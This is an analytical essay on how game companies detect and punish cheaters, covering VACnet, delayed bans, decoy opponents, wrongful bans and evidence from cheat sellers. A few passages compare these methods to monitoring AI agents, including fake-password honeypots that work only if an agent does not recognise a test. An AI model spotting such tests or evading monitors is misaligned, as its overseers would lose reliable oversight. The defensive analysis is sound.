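Restrained cheaters are harder to detect because their play can look like that of skilled honest players. Many aimbots have settings that make the aim smoother or less accurate. If the company lowers the threshold far enough to catch people who use these settings, it also flags many of its best players.

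Collecting more shots from each player helps, up to a point. Suppose a cheat improves each shot by a fifth of the standard deviation across a player's shots, and the company sets the threshold so that it flags one honest player in 10,000. If all honest players were equally good and the variation followed a normal distribution, the company would catch about 2 cheaters in 10,000 from a single shot. It would catch about 9% of them by averaging 140 shots, and about 84% by averaging 560. This is presumably one reason VACnet examined so many shots together.

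But honest players differ in skill, and recording more shots does not average out those differences. If a cheat makes an average player perform like a strong one, more shots will only make the player look more reliably strong. Earlier researchers looked for players whose results were too good for their apparent skill. Zhang and colleagues note that this method has trouble detecting cheaters who are already skilled.

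Cheaters who hold back give up some of their advantage. A person with a wallhack has to ignore some of what it shows, and a person with an aimbot has to lose some fights that the program could have won. Zhang and colleagues argue that perfect imitation is therefore pointless, because a cheat that makes somebody play exactly like a normal player gives no advantage. This is true if the cheater has to play like an average person, but less convincing if the cheater can play like an expert, because an average player would still gain a lot without doing anything an honest expert couldn't do.

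The research offers only limited evidence about people trying to avoid detection. Choi and colleagues asked their players to adjust the aimbot to look as human as possible, and they report that BotScreen still performed well. But the players could not see the detector's results and try again, as a cheat seller would over several months. Choi and colleagues argue that a more technical attack would be impractical because the attacker could not inspect the model and would have only about 17 milliseconds to calculate each movement.

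Zhang and colleagues picked out 22 cheaters from their existing data who resembled honest players, and XGuardian caught 18 of them. To qualify, a cheater needed only one feature within 10% of the honest average, though two experienced players also confirmed that the cheating was hard to see. XGuardian did not exist when these cheaters played, so the result shows how well it detects ordinary restrained cheating, not cheating adapted to evade it. Dhinge and colleagues describe earlier research in which aimbots that imitated human mouse movements escaped most common detectors but were easier to catch when they helped the player more.

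Some cheating leaves no trace in a player's aim. XGuardian cannot detect somebody who switches a wallhack off during fights, or who passes hidden information to teammates. It also cannot assess a player who gets no kills. According to WIN.gg's *Valve used Overwatch to train machines to combat CSGO cheating*, Valve's McDonald hoped to train VACnet on a player's whole match, so that it could recognise cheats such as wallhacks that are hard to see in individual shots.

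### VACnet since Counter-Strike 2

Since Counter-Strike 2 replaced CS:GO in 2023, players have repeatedly hoped that Valve had solved the cheating problem. In spring 2024, Valve's servers began cancelling matches for "irregular gameplay". Dot Esports reported that the tracking site CS2stats had counted at least 26,000 banned accounts in almost two weeks. *Has Valve finally fixed the CS2 anti-cheat?* warned at the time that wallhacks would be harder to detect than blatant cheats. After a later overnight update, Blazewicz's *A beautiful thing is happening* reported complaints that Valve was detecting even the most discreet cheats, including DMA cheats.

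These gains evidently did not last. In July 2026, rage hackers overran Premier, the game's main ranked mode, for about a week, according to rdy.gg's *VACnet update detects rage hackers and patches exploit* (2026). They often joined in pairs so that their teammates could not vote them out. Valve released an update on July 29, and reports of bans followed immediately.

Part of the improvement probably came from repairing VACnet rather than making it better at recognising cheats. PlayGround.ru's *VAC ожил* reports that Valve fixed a bug that had let some offenders avoid VACnet's check. Cheaters cannot change a detector that runs on the server, but they may still be able to exploit a mistake in how the play gets to it.

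The update seems to have affected blatant cheaters most. rdy.gg could not confirm claims that the update also caught people pretending to play honestly. An anonymous cheat developer told the site that the company's "least intrusive offerings are still fine", but that rage hacking in Premier might be over unless somebody found another exploit. The developer had a commercial reason to reassure customers about the surviving products. Still, this is the pattern to expect from a detector with a strict threshold.

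In August Valve brought back something like Overwatch. PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) describes a test in which a small group of invited players watch suspicious clips and answer four questions about each, covering help with aiming, wallhacks, scripts that automate jumping and signs that a bot is playing. Valve uses the answers to train VACnet, but unlike the old Overwatch verdicts, they do not directly lead to a punishment (Antipov, *Читеры в панике*, 2026). Asking about each kind of cheating separately should give VACnet more to learn from than a single verdict. It may also give Valve more examples of wallhacks, if the reviewers can recognise them.

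Players were still unhappy in September. The headline of GamesRadar+'s *Counter-Strike 2 update adds new 3v3 mode, music, and chicken eggs* quotes a complaint that the game was dying "without a working anti-cheat". From October 9, players reported another wave of interrupted matches. Antipov writes that cheat sellers were telling customers to avoid ranked play, and that even some people using cautious settings said Valve had caught them. One seller claimed, without evidence, that the chance of a ban in Premier was 99.9%.

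If those reports are right, Valve has made progress against restrained cheating too. The sellers' warnings are fairly good evidence that something changed, because telling customers not to use a product is bad for business. But Valve has not confirmed an update or published the number of bans, and an interrupted match does not always lead to a permanent ban. Some players also complained of false detections, but outsiders cannot check those complaints.

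By early December, GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie* reported that blatant cheaters, previously in one match out of three, had almost disappeared, or at least the more obvious ones had. A count of blatant cheaters would fall whether cheaters had stopped or had just become more careful.

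## Responses to a detection: bans, restrictions and mistakes

When a company detects a cheat, it can ban the account immediately, ban it later, or let the player keep playing with some restriction. The choice affects how many matches the cheater spoils, how much the cheat developer learns about the detection, and how much harm a mistaken detection does.

Koskinas, writing in */dev* in 2024 as mirageofpenguins, tracked detection and action separately for League of Legends. Time to detection is the number of days a new cheat or a new version of one goes unnoticed. Time to action is the number of games a cheater plays before a ban. Riot could shorten the time to action by banning every detected cheater immediately, but Koskinas warns that cheat developers would then update their products sooner and that Riot would take longer to detect the new versions.

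### Banning now or later

In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez explains how immediate bans help cheat developers. A developer can change one part of the cheat, run it on a new account and see whether a ban follows. After enough attempts, the developer knows what Riot detected and can avoid it. If bans come days later, every attempt takes days, so Riot sometimes lets cheaters keep playing after it has identified them. In an earlier */dev* article, also written before Vanguard came to League of Legends, mirageofpenguins wrote that Riot uses the delay to make its bans look arbitrary.

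Valve also delays its bans. Valve Developer Community's *Valve Anti-Cheat*, a wiki page on Valve's site, says the system flags an account immediately but usually waits between a few days and a week before banning it. If Valve bans many accounts together, in a ban wave, the cheat's developer can learn very little from the timing, because customers who started on different days and used different settings all lose their accounts at once.

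In an example with invented numbers, a cheat has 100 customers who each play 10 matches a day. They stop playing when the cheat is detected and return when its developer releases a working version. The game company always needs 10 days to detect a new version.

| | Immediate bans | Bans after 5 days |
|---|---|---|
| Matches spoiled before the bans | 100 | 5,000 |
| Days the developer needs to avoid detection again | 2 | 15 |
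| Matches spoiled before the company detects the new version | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Length of the whole cycle | 12 days | 30 days |
| **Average matches spoiled per day** | **about 840** | **500** |

Waiting is better here only because it slows the developer down so much. If the developer needed 15 days either way, immediate bans would reduce the average to about 400 matches a day, and waiting would only spoil more matches. This is probably the case with rage hackers. Koskinas says Riot's behavioural detection removes them almost instantly, and such a ban reveals little because anyone watching can see the reason for it.

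Besides annoying honest players, the delay may create new cheaters, an effect the table leaves out. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (2020) found that people take up cheating after seeing it or losing to it. The study estimated from changes in kill patterns that 2,980 banned players had cheated for an average of four days before their bans.

Companies can undo some of the damage cheaters do. Chavez said Riot was working on a way to give back the ranking points that players lose to a cheater. *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Update* (2025), which covers the anti-cheat system in Activision's Call of Duty shooters, announced similar refunds, at first covering the two weeks before a ban. Players who won alongside a cheater could lose the points they had gained.

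Activision has moved towards faster bans. GamerHeadlines' *Call Of Duty Anti-Cheat Boss Explains Ban Reviews* (2026) summarises an interview that David Andrews, who heads the Ricochet team, gave to IGN in September. Andrews no longer sees large ban waves as the main answer and would rather keep cheaters out of matches or remove them quickly. He agrees that every ban gives cheat developers information, but responds by continually developing new detections. According to GamingTrend's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat provides update ahead of Black Ops 7 launch*, Activision acted on cheating accounts within an hour in Black Ops 6 and planned to remove users of some cheats immediately in the next game. It declined to name those cheats because cheaters also read its blog posts.

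A company can presumably risk revealing one of its methods for detecting a cheat if it has several independent ones, but it should be more careful if it has only one. Game companies can also wait before acting because a spoiled match does limited harm. This suggests that a developer should rarely wait when an AI agent is about to delete important data, even if stopping the agent reveals what the monitor noticed.

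### Matching suspects with one another

A company can respond to suspected cheating with something milder than a ban. Because honest players far outnumber cheaters, many of the people a detector flags may be innocent, and a milder response does them less harm.

If wrongly banning an honest player does 19 times as much harm as banning a cheater does good, the company should ban only when it is at least 95% sure that the player is cheating. At 95%, it bans 19 cheaters for every honest player, so the harm equals the good. If moving an honest player to a separate group of matches for a few days does only as much harm as moving a cheater does good, being 50% sure is enough. These ratios are invented, but they show how the same detector can justify moving a player but not banning them.

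Valve's version is called Trust Factor. Game Informer's *Valve Instituting Steam-Wide "Trust Factor" System For Counter-Strike* (2017) reported its announcement on November 15, 2017. The system matches Counter-Strike players based on how they behave in multiplayer games on Steam, Valve's store and gaming platform. In its announcement, quoted by Kotaku Australia, Valve mentioned total time spent playing CS:GO, time spent on other games and how often other players had reported the person for cheating.

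Trust Factor had already been running for six months. McDonald, the Valve programmer behind VACnet, said that Trust Factor groups likely cheaters together so that they affect fewer honest players, but does not stop them from cheating. WIN.gg reports that during those six months, when somebody complained on Steam's forums that the game was full of cheaters, Valve would look up the person's trust score and find a link to 50 accounts, 49 of them banned for cheating. This suggests that cheaters were meeting other cheaters, but it does not show how much cheating fell for everyone else.

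An honest player with a low score would have the same experience and might never learn why. Steam Support's *CS2* page says players cannot check their own score. Players who suspect theirs is low can email Valve. Otherwise, Valve recommends linking a phone number to the account and continuing to play legitimately. A group of friends gets the score of its lowest-scoring member, so a suspect can't get into better matches by playing with a trusted friend. Some players see a warning if a friend's score will make their matches worse.

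Activision puts suspected Call of Duty accounts in separate matches while it investigates them. According to its 2025 update, an account may go into this Limited Matchmaking if its behaviour suddenly changes, or if it is brand new and has improbable results. The suspect's whole party goes too, as in Counter-Strike. Activision said these accounts made up less than 0.15% of players and that it had recently sped up the reviews, but it did not say how many of them turned out to be cheating. Techopedia reports that Activision also separates players whose computers fail its attestation checks, without necessarily banning them.

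### Demanding more security from suspects

Riot's restrictions let a suspect keep playing after turning on security features that make cheating harder. Chavez says Riot uses them for players whose activity is very suspicious but not clearly cheating, and for some detected cheaters it wants to give another chance. Riot first required only a more recent Windows update, then began requiring the TPM and Secure Boot, including on Windows 10. Riot was considering further protections when Chavez wrote in 2024.

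An honest player who receives a restriction loses some time but can comply and keep playing. A cheater has to give up some methods of cheating, even if Riot never proves anything. Mistaken restrictions do the most harm to players whose computers cannot meet the requirements, because they are effectively banned.

Restrictions also raise Riot's average time to action, because a restricted cheater who eventually cheats again is banned later than they otherwise would have been. Chavez argues that restrictions don't affect the share of matches with a cheater, because cheating is harder in the meantime.

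By analogy, a developer could take away a suspect AI agent's internet access or require approval for more of its actions while somebody investigates. This would do little harm if the suspicion were wrong, provided the agent could still do its work.

### Weakening a cheater during the match

Activision wanted to keep detected cheaters in the game so that it could study their software, without letting them ruin matches. Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2022) says the solution began with a comment like "Wouldn't it be funny if…" and describes three of the results:

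- Damage Shield greatly reduces the damage a cheater does to other players.
- Cloaking makes other players invisible and inaudible to the cheater.
- Disarm takes away all of the cheater's weapons, including fists.

These measures also give away some information. Activision acknowledges that a cheater who keeps shooting a shielded player will eventually realise what has happened. But the cheater still does not learn which part of the cheat Activision detected, and in the meantime Activision collects data that helps it find others using similar software.

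Activision said that players submitted fewer reports of cheating while the measures were active, with small increases when cheaters changed tactics. It was also banning cheaters in waves during this period, including more than 180,000 accounts since its previous update. Activision gives these bans as a possible reason for the decline, so the drop in player reports does not show how much the weakening achieved by itself.

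According to Call of Duty's *RICOCHET Anti-Cheat Progress Report* (2023), RICOCHET weakened four players in Modern Warfare II for every one that other players reported. This suggests that it often acted before anyone complained. The ratio does not show how many cheaters both RICOCHET and the players missed.

The same report describes Quicksand, a measure that Activision abandoned. It slowed or froze cheaters and sometimes rearranged their controls, so that the key for walking forwards made them walk backwards. It worked well in testing, but very slow opponents also distracted honest players.

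Activision tried warnings and penalties against another kind of cheating, the use of add-on devices to gain an unfair advantage. In the first two weeks of a new detection, use of the devices fell by 59%. Of the users counted, 57% did not use a device again. Two weeks is a short test, and Activision says cheat makers began looking for ways around the detection as soon as it was announced.

### Decoys that only a cheat would notice

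The 2023 report also introduced Hallucinations, which are fake opponents that honest players cannot see. Activision uses them to confuse confirmed cheaters and, secretly, to test suspects. They work roughly as follows:

1. The server finishes calculating where everyone is and prepares an update for the suspect's client.
2. It copies the entry for a real player into an unused place in the update and changes details such as the position. The decoy might stand inside a wall, where nobody can see it.
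3. The client stores the decoy in memory like any other player. A wallhack displays it, and an aimbot may aim at it.
4. The server records whether the suspect reacts.

The decoy cannot block a doorway or stop a team from winning, because the server changes only the update it sends, not its own record of the match.

One reaction could be a coincidence, since honest players sometimes look at walls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an honest player appears to react to 5% of decoys and someone with a wallhack reacts to 50%. Each reaction then multiplies the odds of cheating by 10. If 1% of players have a wallhack, the odds start at 1 to 99. After one reaction, the probability of cheating is about 9%. If the player reacts to three decoys out of three, it is about 91%, assuming the coincidences are independent.

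Decoys can also expose restrained cheaters. An honest expert may predict where a real opponent will appear, but has no reason to react to a fake one. But a pixelbot should not react to a decoy either, because the decoy never appears on the screen.

Cheat developers can respond to decoys by programming their software to recognise them. Two add-ons for the original Counter-Strike used decoys more than a decade earlier, but they stopped working once developers noticed that the decoys always behaved the same way. Activision's engineers therefore made their decoys' behaviour easy to change. They argue that decoys reverse the usual situation, in which a cheat only has to imitate a person and the company has to spot the imitation. With decoys, the company does the imitating, which they think is easier.

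The engineers tested the decoys with three popular cheat programs, and every feature they could test treated the decoys as real players. The decoys were therefore convincing when Activision introduced them, but the tests didn't measure how many cheaters they caught or how long they stayed convincing.

The equivalent for an AI agent might be a fake password that the agent has no reason to use in its task. This is an inference, and the method would work only if the agent didn't recognise the password as a test.

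### Account bans and hardware bans

A banned cheater loses only the account. That may be a big loss for someone who has played on it for years, but many cheaters treat accounts as disposable. Riot's games are free, so a banned cheater can create another account or buy one. Kicevski (2026), in *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Team Details Its Fight Against an $8.5 Billion*, describes a market in stolen accounts, older accounts and accounts ready for ranked play.

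Suppose a replacement account costs $5 and lasts for 10 matches. Bans then add 50 cents to the cost of each match, which probably won't deter someone who already pays $100 a month for a cheat. If each ban also forced the cheater to spend $100 on replacing or disguising parts of the computer, bans would add $10.50 to each match.

A hardware ban is meant to stop a banned player from returning with another account. The company records identifying details of the computer, such as the key built into its TPM, and bans other accounts used on it. GamesRadar's *After nearly 15 years, League of Legends finally gets the anti-cheat boost* (2024) reported that Riot introduced hardware bans to League of Legends in May 2024. Activision issued more than 70,000 new hardware bans for Call of Duty in August 2026, according to Kicevski.

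Cheaters try to get round hardware bans with spoofers, tools that disguise the computer's identity. Using a spoofer carries its own risk. Koskinas has a category for players whose anti-cheat session is too corrupted to show which cheat they used, and says many of them were trying to get round a hardware ban. Riot also tries to reduce the supply of new accounts, and removed 3.5 million unsold accounts that bots had prepared shortly after Vanguard came to League of Legends.

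When new accounts are harder to get, cheaters have more reason to steal existing ones. Chavez reports that Riot eventually reverses 4% of Valorant cheating bans because somebody had taken over the account. Riot banned 3.6 million accounts for cheating in the game's first four years, so about 144,000 of those bans would be reversed if that rate held throughout. The detections may all have been correct even though the accounts' owners were innocent. Hardware bans also affect innocent people, such as those who unknowingly buy a banned computer second-hand.

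### Wrongful bans

In July 2010, Valve admitted that it had wrongly banned about 12,000 Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2 players over a two-week period (Alexander, 2010, *Valve Addresses 12,000 Erroneous MW2 Steam Bans*). Valve's president, Gabe Newell, explained the mistake in an apology reproduced in Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve Apologise For VAC Goof*. Valve's anti-cheat software compared a program file on disk with the copy in memory, but Steam had sometimes updated the file after that copy was loaded, so the two did not match. Valve reversed the bans and gave each player two copies of its game Left 4 Dead 2, one of them to give away.

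Before that, support staff had reportedly told the players that they could not help, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Valve offers free game after 12,000 false bans*. Tom's Hardware's *Valve Owns Up To Modern Warfare 2 Error* says players were told their only option was to buy the game again.

In October 2023, an AMD graphics driver caused Counter-Strike 2 players to be banned by mistake. The driver's new Anti-Lag+ feature reduced the delay between a player's input and the picture. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Counter-Strikes Itself, Pulls Driver After Anti-Lag Feature Causes CS2 Bans* explains that the driver did this by redirecting functions inside the game, which Valve's software treated as cheating. After players reported the problem on Reddit, Valve warned AMD's customers on October 13 not to use the feature (PC Gamer, *Valve warns Counter-Strike 2 players*, 2023). AMD withdrew the driver.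 On October 19, Valve updated the game to check for the driver and began reversing the bans. TechSpot says the feature also led to bans in Warzone and Apex Legends.

Valve reversed what it called a small number of wrongful bans in Counter-Strike 2 on December 8, 2025, and another group in January 2026. PCGamesN's *Sizable VAC ban wave hits supposedly innocent CS2 players* (2026) reported dozens of complaints in the hours after the January update. One came from Timur Aisin, who was banned while playing a map from the update that he had helped design. Valve said it had fixed the fault, but its notice did not explain the cause or give an exact number of bans.

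Riot reports very few mistakes. In 2024 mirageofpenguins put false positives in League of Legends at less than 1 in 10,000 bans, with an average suspension of under 72 hours. That would be fewer than about 18 mistakes in the more than 175,000 bans Riot had issued. The figure covers only mistakes that Riot recognised, and excludes stolen accounts and second-hand computers. Because it is a share of bans, it can't be compared directly with the false positive rates of behavioural detectors, which are shares of honest players.

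In the 2010 and AMD cases, the software correctly detected that the game's code had changed but wrongly attributed the change to the player. Such mistakes affect many people at once, and repeating the check gives the same wrong result. A short delay before banning could help if the company used it to investigate why thousands of accounts had suddenly triggered the same detection, or why they all had the same new driver.

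### How companies review their decisions

Andrews told IGN that automated systems issue the vast majority of Call of Duty bans, and that these systems "have been reviewed", in GamerHeadlines' words. This seems to mean that people check how the systems make decisions, not every ban. For individual cases, Activision can use records of the player's input, changes in the player's long-term results and a tool that reconstructs the whole match.

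That month, Activision's software mistakenly banned FormaL, a professional player for the team OpTic, during a test of Modern Warfare 4. OpTic complained publicly that he had been banned for playing too well. Activision quickly reversed the ban and said that two separate detections had overlapped in an unusual way (Parreno, 2026, *Call of Duty RICOCHET Team Just Admitted They Placed An Erroneous Player*). Parreno asks whether a player without an audience would have got the same treatment.

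Human review does not prevent mistakes either. Also in September, a well-known streamer of the shooter Wardogs reported a cheater but was permanently banned instead, because a human moderator had mixed up the two players. yasimas (2026), in *新作FPSの「AIアンチチート」で有名配信者が誤BAN、CEOが謝罪*, explains that an AI system looks for cheating and people then review the cases. The developer, Bulkhead, soon reversed the ban.

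Appeals are difficult for companies because guilty players appeal too. According to Chavez, cheaters often claim that someone stole their account, and Riot can tell when they are lying. But mirageofpenguins admits that it is sometimes impossible to establish who originally owned an account, especially if several people shared it. Some innocent players will therefore fail to prove their case.

### Secret rules and outside scrutiny

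Companies keep their detection rules secret for the same reason they delay bans. A published list of what triggers a ban would save cheat developers the trouble of testing. Valve gives two other reasons for not listing the factors in Trust Factor: it does not want players to worry about particular actions while they play, and the list would soon be out of date.

Secrecy also means that a banned player often cannot tell what to dispute. Someone banned because of a graphics driver might not know that the driver was the cause, and a general denial looks the same whether it is true or false. Counter-Strike players have a lot to lose, because these bans are permanent and also stop them from trading their items. Parreno points out that outsiders cannot independently check how common wrongful bans are in Call of Duty.

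The public record gives good reason for more scrutiny. In three incidents (in 2010, in the AMD case and in January 2026), players complained publicly before Valve admitted the mistake. Complaints helped because many people had the same problem at the same time and could compare their experiences. A mistake that affects one person with an unusual computer would be much harder to notice.

Companies have become more willing to discuss their anti-cheat work. *Call of Duty's RICOCHET Lead Took Questions on Cheating and Ranked Play* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that Andrews answered players' questions on Reddit on November 17, including some about limited matchmaking. Such answers help players understand the general approach, but they can't show whether a particular ban was correct.

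Companies have good reason to keep the details of current detections secret, but this reason doesn't extend to most other information. A company could publish how many bans it reverses, why, and how long the reversals take, as Riot has partly done, without helping anyone write a cheat. It could also let an outside auditor see the detection rules in confidence, examine a random sample of bans, and test the software on honest players' computers with new drivers and unusual hardware. A random sample matters because appeals reveal only the mistakes that somebody noticed and had the patience to dispute.

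## Evidence on which defences worked

Game companies publish few figures that outsiders can check. Cheat sellers have to tell customers what a cheat costs and whether it works that day, so their websites provide some of the best evidence about which defences cause them trouble. Collins and colleagues collected this information in late 2023 and compared it with their own tests of the defences.

### How much money cheats make

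The researchers found cheat sites through web searches, then followed a traffic-measuring service's suggestions of similar sites until no new ones appeared. They kept sites with more than 5,000 visits a month and left out Chinese and Korean ones, which gave them 80. The sites do not publish their sales, so the researchers estimated them:

monthly revenue = average price of a month's access × monthly visits × share of visitors who buy

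The revenue estimates are based on 0.7% to 4% of visitors buying, the range that the software company Salesforce suggests for online shops in general. Sky Cheats, for example, had 197,463 visits a month and charged an average of $92.43, which gives an estimated revenue of about $128,000 to $730,000 a month. For all 80 sites, the estimate is $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year.

The highest estimate is 5.7 times the lowest only because it uses 4% instead of 0.7%, so the range doesn't account for any error in the traffic or price data.

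The true figure is probably towards the top of the range or above it. When Bungie, the maker of the shooter Destiny 2, sued the seller Veteran Cheats, it subpoenaed payment records that showed 5,848 sales of Destiny 2 cheats in 19 months. The model would have predicted at most 3,699. Another seller, Cheat Army, had 1,188 active customers on the chat service Discord, close to the maximum of 1,244 estimated from its web traffic. The estimate also leaves out cheats sold through forums or on Asian sites.

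### Testing the defences of eleven games

Collins and colleagues then ran 14 tests on the anti-cheat software of 11 popular shooters. They wrote their own test programs, because using real cheats in live matches would have raised ethical problems. The tests included changing the game's files, inserting code into the running game and loading unapproved code into the kernel. The researchers ran each test in the game's menu and again during matches, and gave the software up to two full matches to react.

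The study ranked the games by how many attempts the software stopped and how severely it responded. Valorant came first and Fortnite second. Counter-Strike 2 and Team Fortress 2, which both use Valve Anti-Cheat, came near the bottom. Battlefield 1, which relies almost entirely on server-side detection and served as a comparison, came last.

Home-made tests put some systems at a disadvantage. Software that looks for the signatures of known cheats was unlikely to detect a new program. The tests also did not trigger VACnet or any other server-side detection, so a low rank indicates weak software on the player's computer, but not necessarily weak anti-cheat overall.

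The researchers also recorded the status pages of nine cheat sites for 37 days. Uptime is the share of that period when a cheat's seller listed it as working.

| Game, strongest software first | Anti-cheat runs in | Mean uptime | Median uptime | Cheats followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from startup | 50% | 52.9% | 17 |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 69.8% | 85.3% | 29 |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 87.7% | 100% | 9 |
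| Rainbow Six Siege | Kernel | 83.3% | 88.6% | 16 |
| The Finals | Kernel | 83.4% | 94.1% | 17 |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 73.8% | 100% | 10 |
| Apex Legends | Kernel | 77.2% | 97.1% | 25 |
| Warzone | Kernel | 72.4% | 100% | 15 |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | 86.2% | 97.1% | 11 |
| Team Fortress 2 | User mode | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| Battlefield 1 | User mode | 98.0% | 100% | 3 |

Collins and colleagues conclude that strong defences make cheating more expensive and less reliable, although they do not prevent it. The strength of a game's anti-cheat software had a correlation of 0.948 with the average price of cheats for that game and −0.765 with the cheats' uptime. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, −1 means that one falls as the other rises, and 0 means no linear relationship. The game's popularity had almost no correlation with price (−0.101).

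### How far the correlations can be trusted

The paper counts any correlation above 0.5 as significant. Both results also pass a standard statistical test, which would require about 0.6 with only 11 games. The 95% confidence interval for the correlation with price runs from about 0.81 to 0.99, but for uptime it runs from −0.31 to −0.94, so the true relationship with uptime could be fairly weak. Even these intervals assume that the 11 games are independent cases, but Valve Anti-Cheat protects two of them and Easy Anti-Cheat protects three.

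The uptime result depends on the games at the top and bottom of the ranking. Among the six in the middle, from Battlefield 2042 to Warzone, cheats for the better-protected games were working more of the time. If those six are spaced evenly by rank, the correlation between strength and uptime is about +0.9, opposite in sign to the overall correlation. Valorant does stand out, but the data do not show that each improvement in anti-cheat software takes cheats offline for longer.

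The published correlations also contain an error. The number of cheats on sale has a correlation of −0.398 with price and +0.358 with anti-cheat strength. If price and strength have a correlation of 0.948, no third variable can have both of those correlations. The correlations with the age of the game have the same problem. Reversing the signs of these two price correlations would remove both contradictions, so the most likely explanation is a sign error, which would not affect the main results.

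Mean uptime is also a poor guide to what a determined buyer could get. In every game except Rainbow Six Siege, at least one cheat was listed as working for all 37 days, even in Valorant, where mean uptime was 50%. A buyer who read reviews and switched sellers might have had no interruption, though a cheat picked at random would often have been down. The uptime figures come from the sellers' own status pages, and sellers have a reason to exaggerate. A cheat can also go offline because an ordinary game update broke it. After one update to The Finals, half the tracked cheats went down within a day.

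It is also unclear which defence was responsible. Riot runs a kernel driver from startup, but it also hides opponents' positions, bans computers and analyses recorded play. Any of these could raise the price of a Valorant cheat, but the study measured only the software on the player's computer and excluded cheats that need special hardware.

Overwatch 2 and Warzone show that a kernel driver is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Overwatch 2 had no driver, yet it ranked above Apex Legends and Warzone, which both had one, and its cheats were expensive. It probably did well because getting caught had serious consequences. It banned accounts for simple code-insertion attempts that other games only blocked, and a banned player needed a new phone number to return. Warzone's driver detected none of the tests that involved the kernel, though its anti-cheat software caught most of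 the others. Warzone was also lenient about bans and did not ban computers at the time.

### What Riot can count

Koskinas groups the cheating that Riot finds by method, based on the cheat each player was running when Riot banned them. A chart shows each method's weekly share of the ranked matches that contained a cheater. Kernel cheats remain the most popular because DMA cheats and pixelbots usually require extra hardware.

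Cheaters appear in about 0.7% of ranked PC matches. Cheats that run inside the game's own process account for less than about 10% of those matches, so they affect less than about 0.07% of ranked PC matches. This is good evidence that Vanguard has nearly closed off this method. The figures don't measure how many former users of these cheats have stopped cheating, and some probably switched to a kernel cheat or a DMA card.

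The chart covers only the cheaters Riot caught. If pixelbots are the hardest cheats to detect, they will look less popular than they are. Bans for a corrupted anti-cheat session, or for how somebody played, don't show which cheating method the player used.

The overall figure has the same weakness. The true rate is about 0.8% if Riot finds 90% of the matches with a cheater, 1.4% if it finds half of them, and 7% if it finds a tenth. Riot could narrow down the true rate by having testers cheat under realistic conditions and counting how many it catches. A developer that counts violations by its AI agents would presumably have the same problem, because the count would fall whether the agents behaved better or the monitor got worse.

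### Why a rising ban total is ambiguous

Most companies publish the number of accounts they ban. GamesRadar+'s *Call of Duty* quotes Activision as saying it banned more than 293,000 accounts in the first half of 2026, although the article's headline says 263,000. Kicevski's *Arena Breakout* (2026) reports that 10,848 accounts were banned from Arena Breakout: Infinite, another shooter, between September 28 and October 11. That is about 775 a day, compared with about 1,600 for Call of Duty. To tell from these rates which game has better defences, one would also need to know how many people play each game and how many of them cheat.

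Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In September 2026, Apex Legends moved to Javelin, the anti-cheat system of its publisher, Electronic Arts (EA). *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement* (Kicevski, 2026) reported that two months later, the new system was banning 51% more cheaters than the old one. Suppose a game used to ban 5,000 accounts a month and now bans 7,500. The table gives three possible reasons for the increase, with invented numbers.

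| | People cheating | Share caught | Accounts banned per person caught | Bans | Cheaters never caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10,000 | 50% | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Better detection | 10,000 | 75% | 1 | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| More cheating | 15,000 | 50% | 1 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Banned players return | 10,000 | 50% | 1.5 | 7,500 | 5,000 |

Only better detection would leave honest players better off. Better detection could plausibly explain the rise in Apex Legends, which followed a change of system, but the switch could also have caught many existing cheaters at once.

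Companies also count the cheating attempts they block, which produces much larger numbers than counting bans. In its first week in Apex Legends, Javelin blocked 265,550 attempts and banned 12,969 accounts, according to GamerHeadlines' *Apex Legends Javelin Anticheat Stops 265,550 Attempts* (2026). That is about 20 blocked attempts for every ban, so the total probably includes many repeated attempts by the same people.

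### EA's match infection rate

EA publishes a more useful measure for Battlefield 6, the "match infection rate", which is the share of matches affected by at least one cheater. The rate was about 2% in the launch week of October 2025, according to VGC's *Only 2% of Battlefield 6 matches during launch week were affected*. PC Gamer's *Battlefield 6 explains how its Javelin anticheat system works* objects that EA cannot count the cheaters it never finds. EA answers that the rate also includes suspects. Its *Battlefield 6* (2026) explains that EA uses evidence too weak for a ban, such as players' reports and videos on social media.

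The table combines EA's monthly updates for 2026 with press reports of them. EA changed its definition in July, so the earlier rates are not directly comparable with the later ones.

| Month | Rate at start | Notable points | Rate at end | Attempts blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2.38% | | 3.60% | 384,918 |
| April | 2.39% | 4.95% on the 19th | 4.68% | 168,568 |
| May | 4.81% | 5.61% on the 11th, 3.14% on the 19th | 5.09% | 218,695 |
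| June | 5.52% | 6.37% on the 11th | 6.59% | 226,592 |
| July | 4.62% | 5.74% on the 13th to 15th | 4.76% | 277,649 |
| August | 4.64% | 2.89% on the 25th | 3.24% | 327,756 |
| September | 3.51% | 3.27% on the 10th | 3.41% | 439,945 |

Part of January's increase came from better detection. EA could now detect six more "stealth" cheats, whose users avoid playing well enough to attract reports, so matches that would previously have counted as clean now counted as infected.

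EA also revises recent figures as evidence comes in. It first gave the rate for December 31 as 3.09% and lowered it to 2.28% a month later. It raised the rate for the end of May from 5.09% to 5.52%. A small change in the latest month's rate therefore means little.

The data from May give the clearest evidence of how long a new defence lasts. EA had been saving up detections and switched them all on when ranked play began on May 12. The rate fell from 5.61% to 3.14% in about a week. Most cheat developers then switched to imitating a working TPM, which the game requires, and this got them past some of the new measures. EA had known about this method but tolerated it because some honest players' motherboards had a faulty TPM implementation. By the end of May the rate was back up to 5.09%, so about four-fifths of the improvement had disappeared in 12 days.

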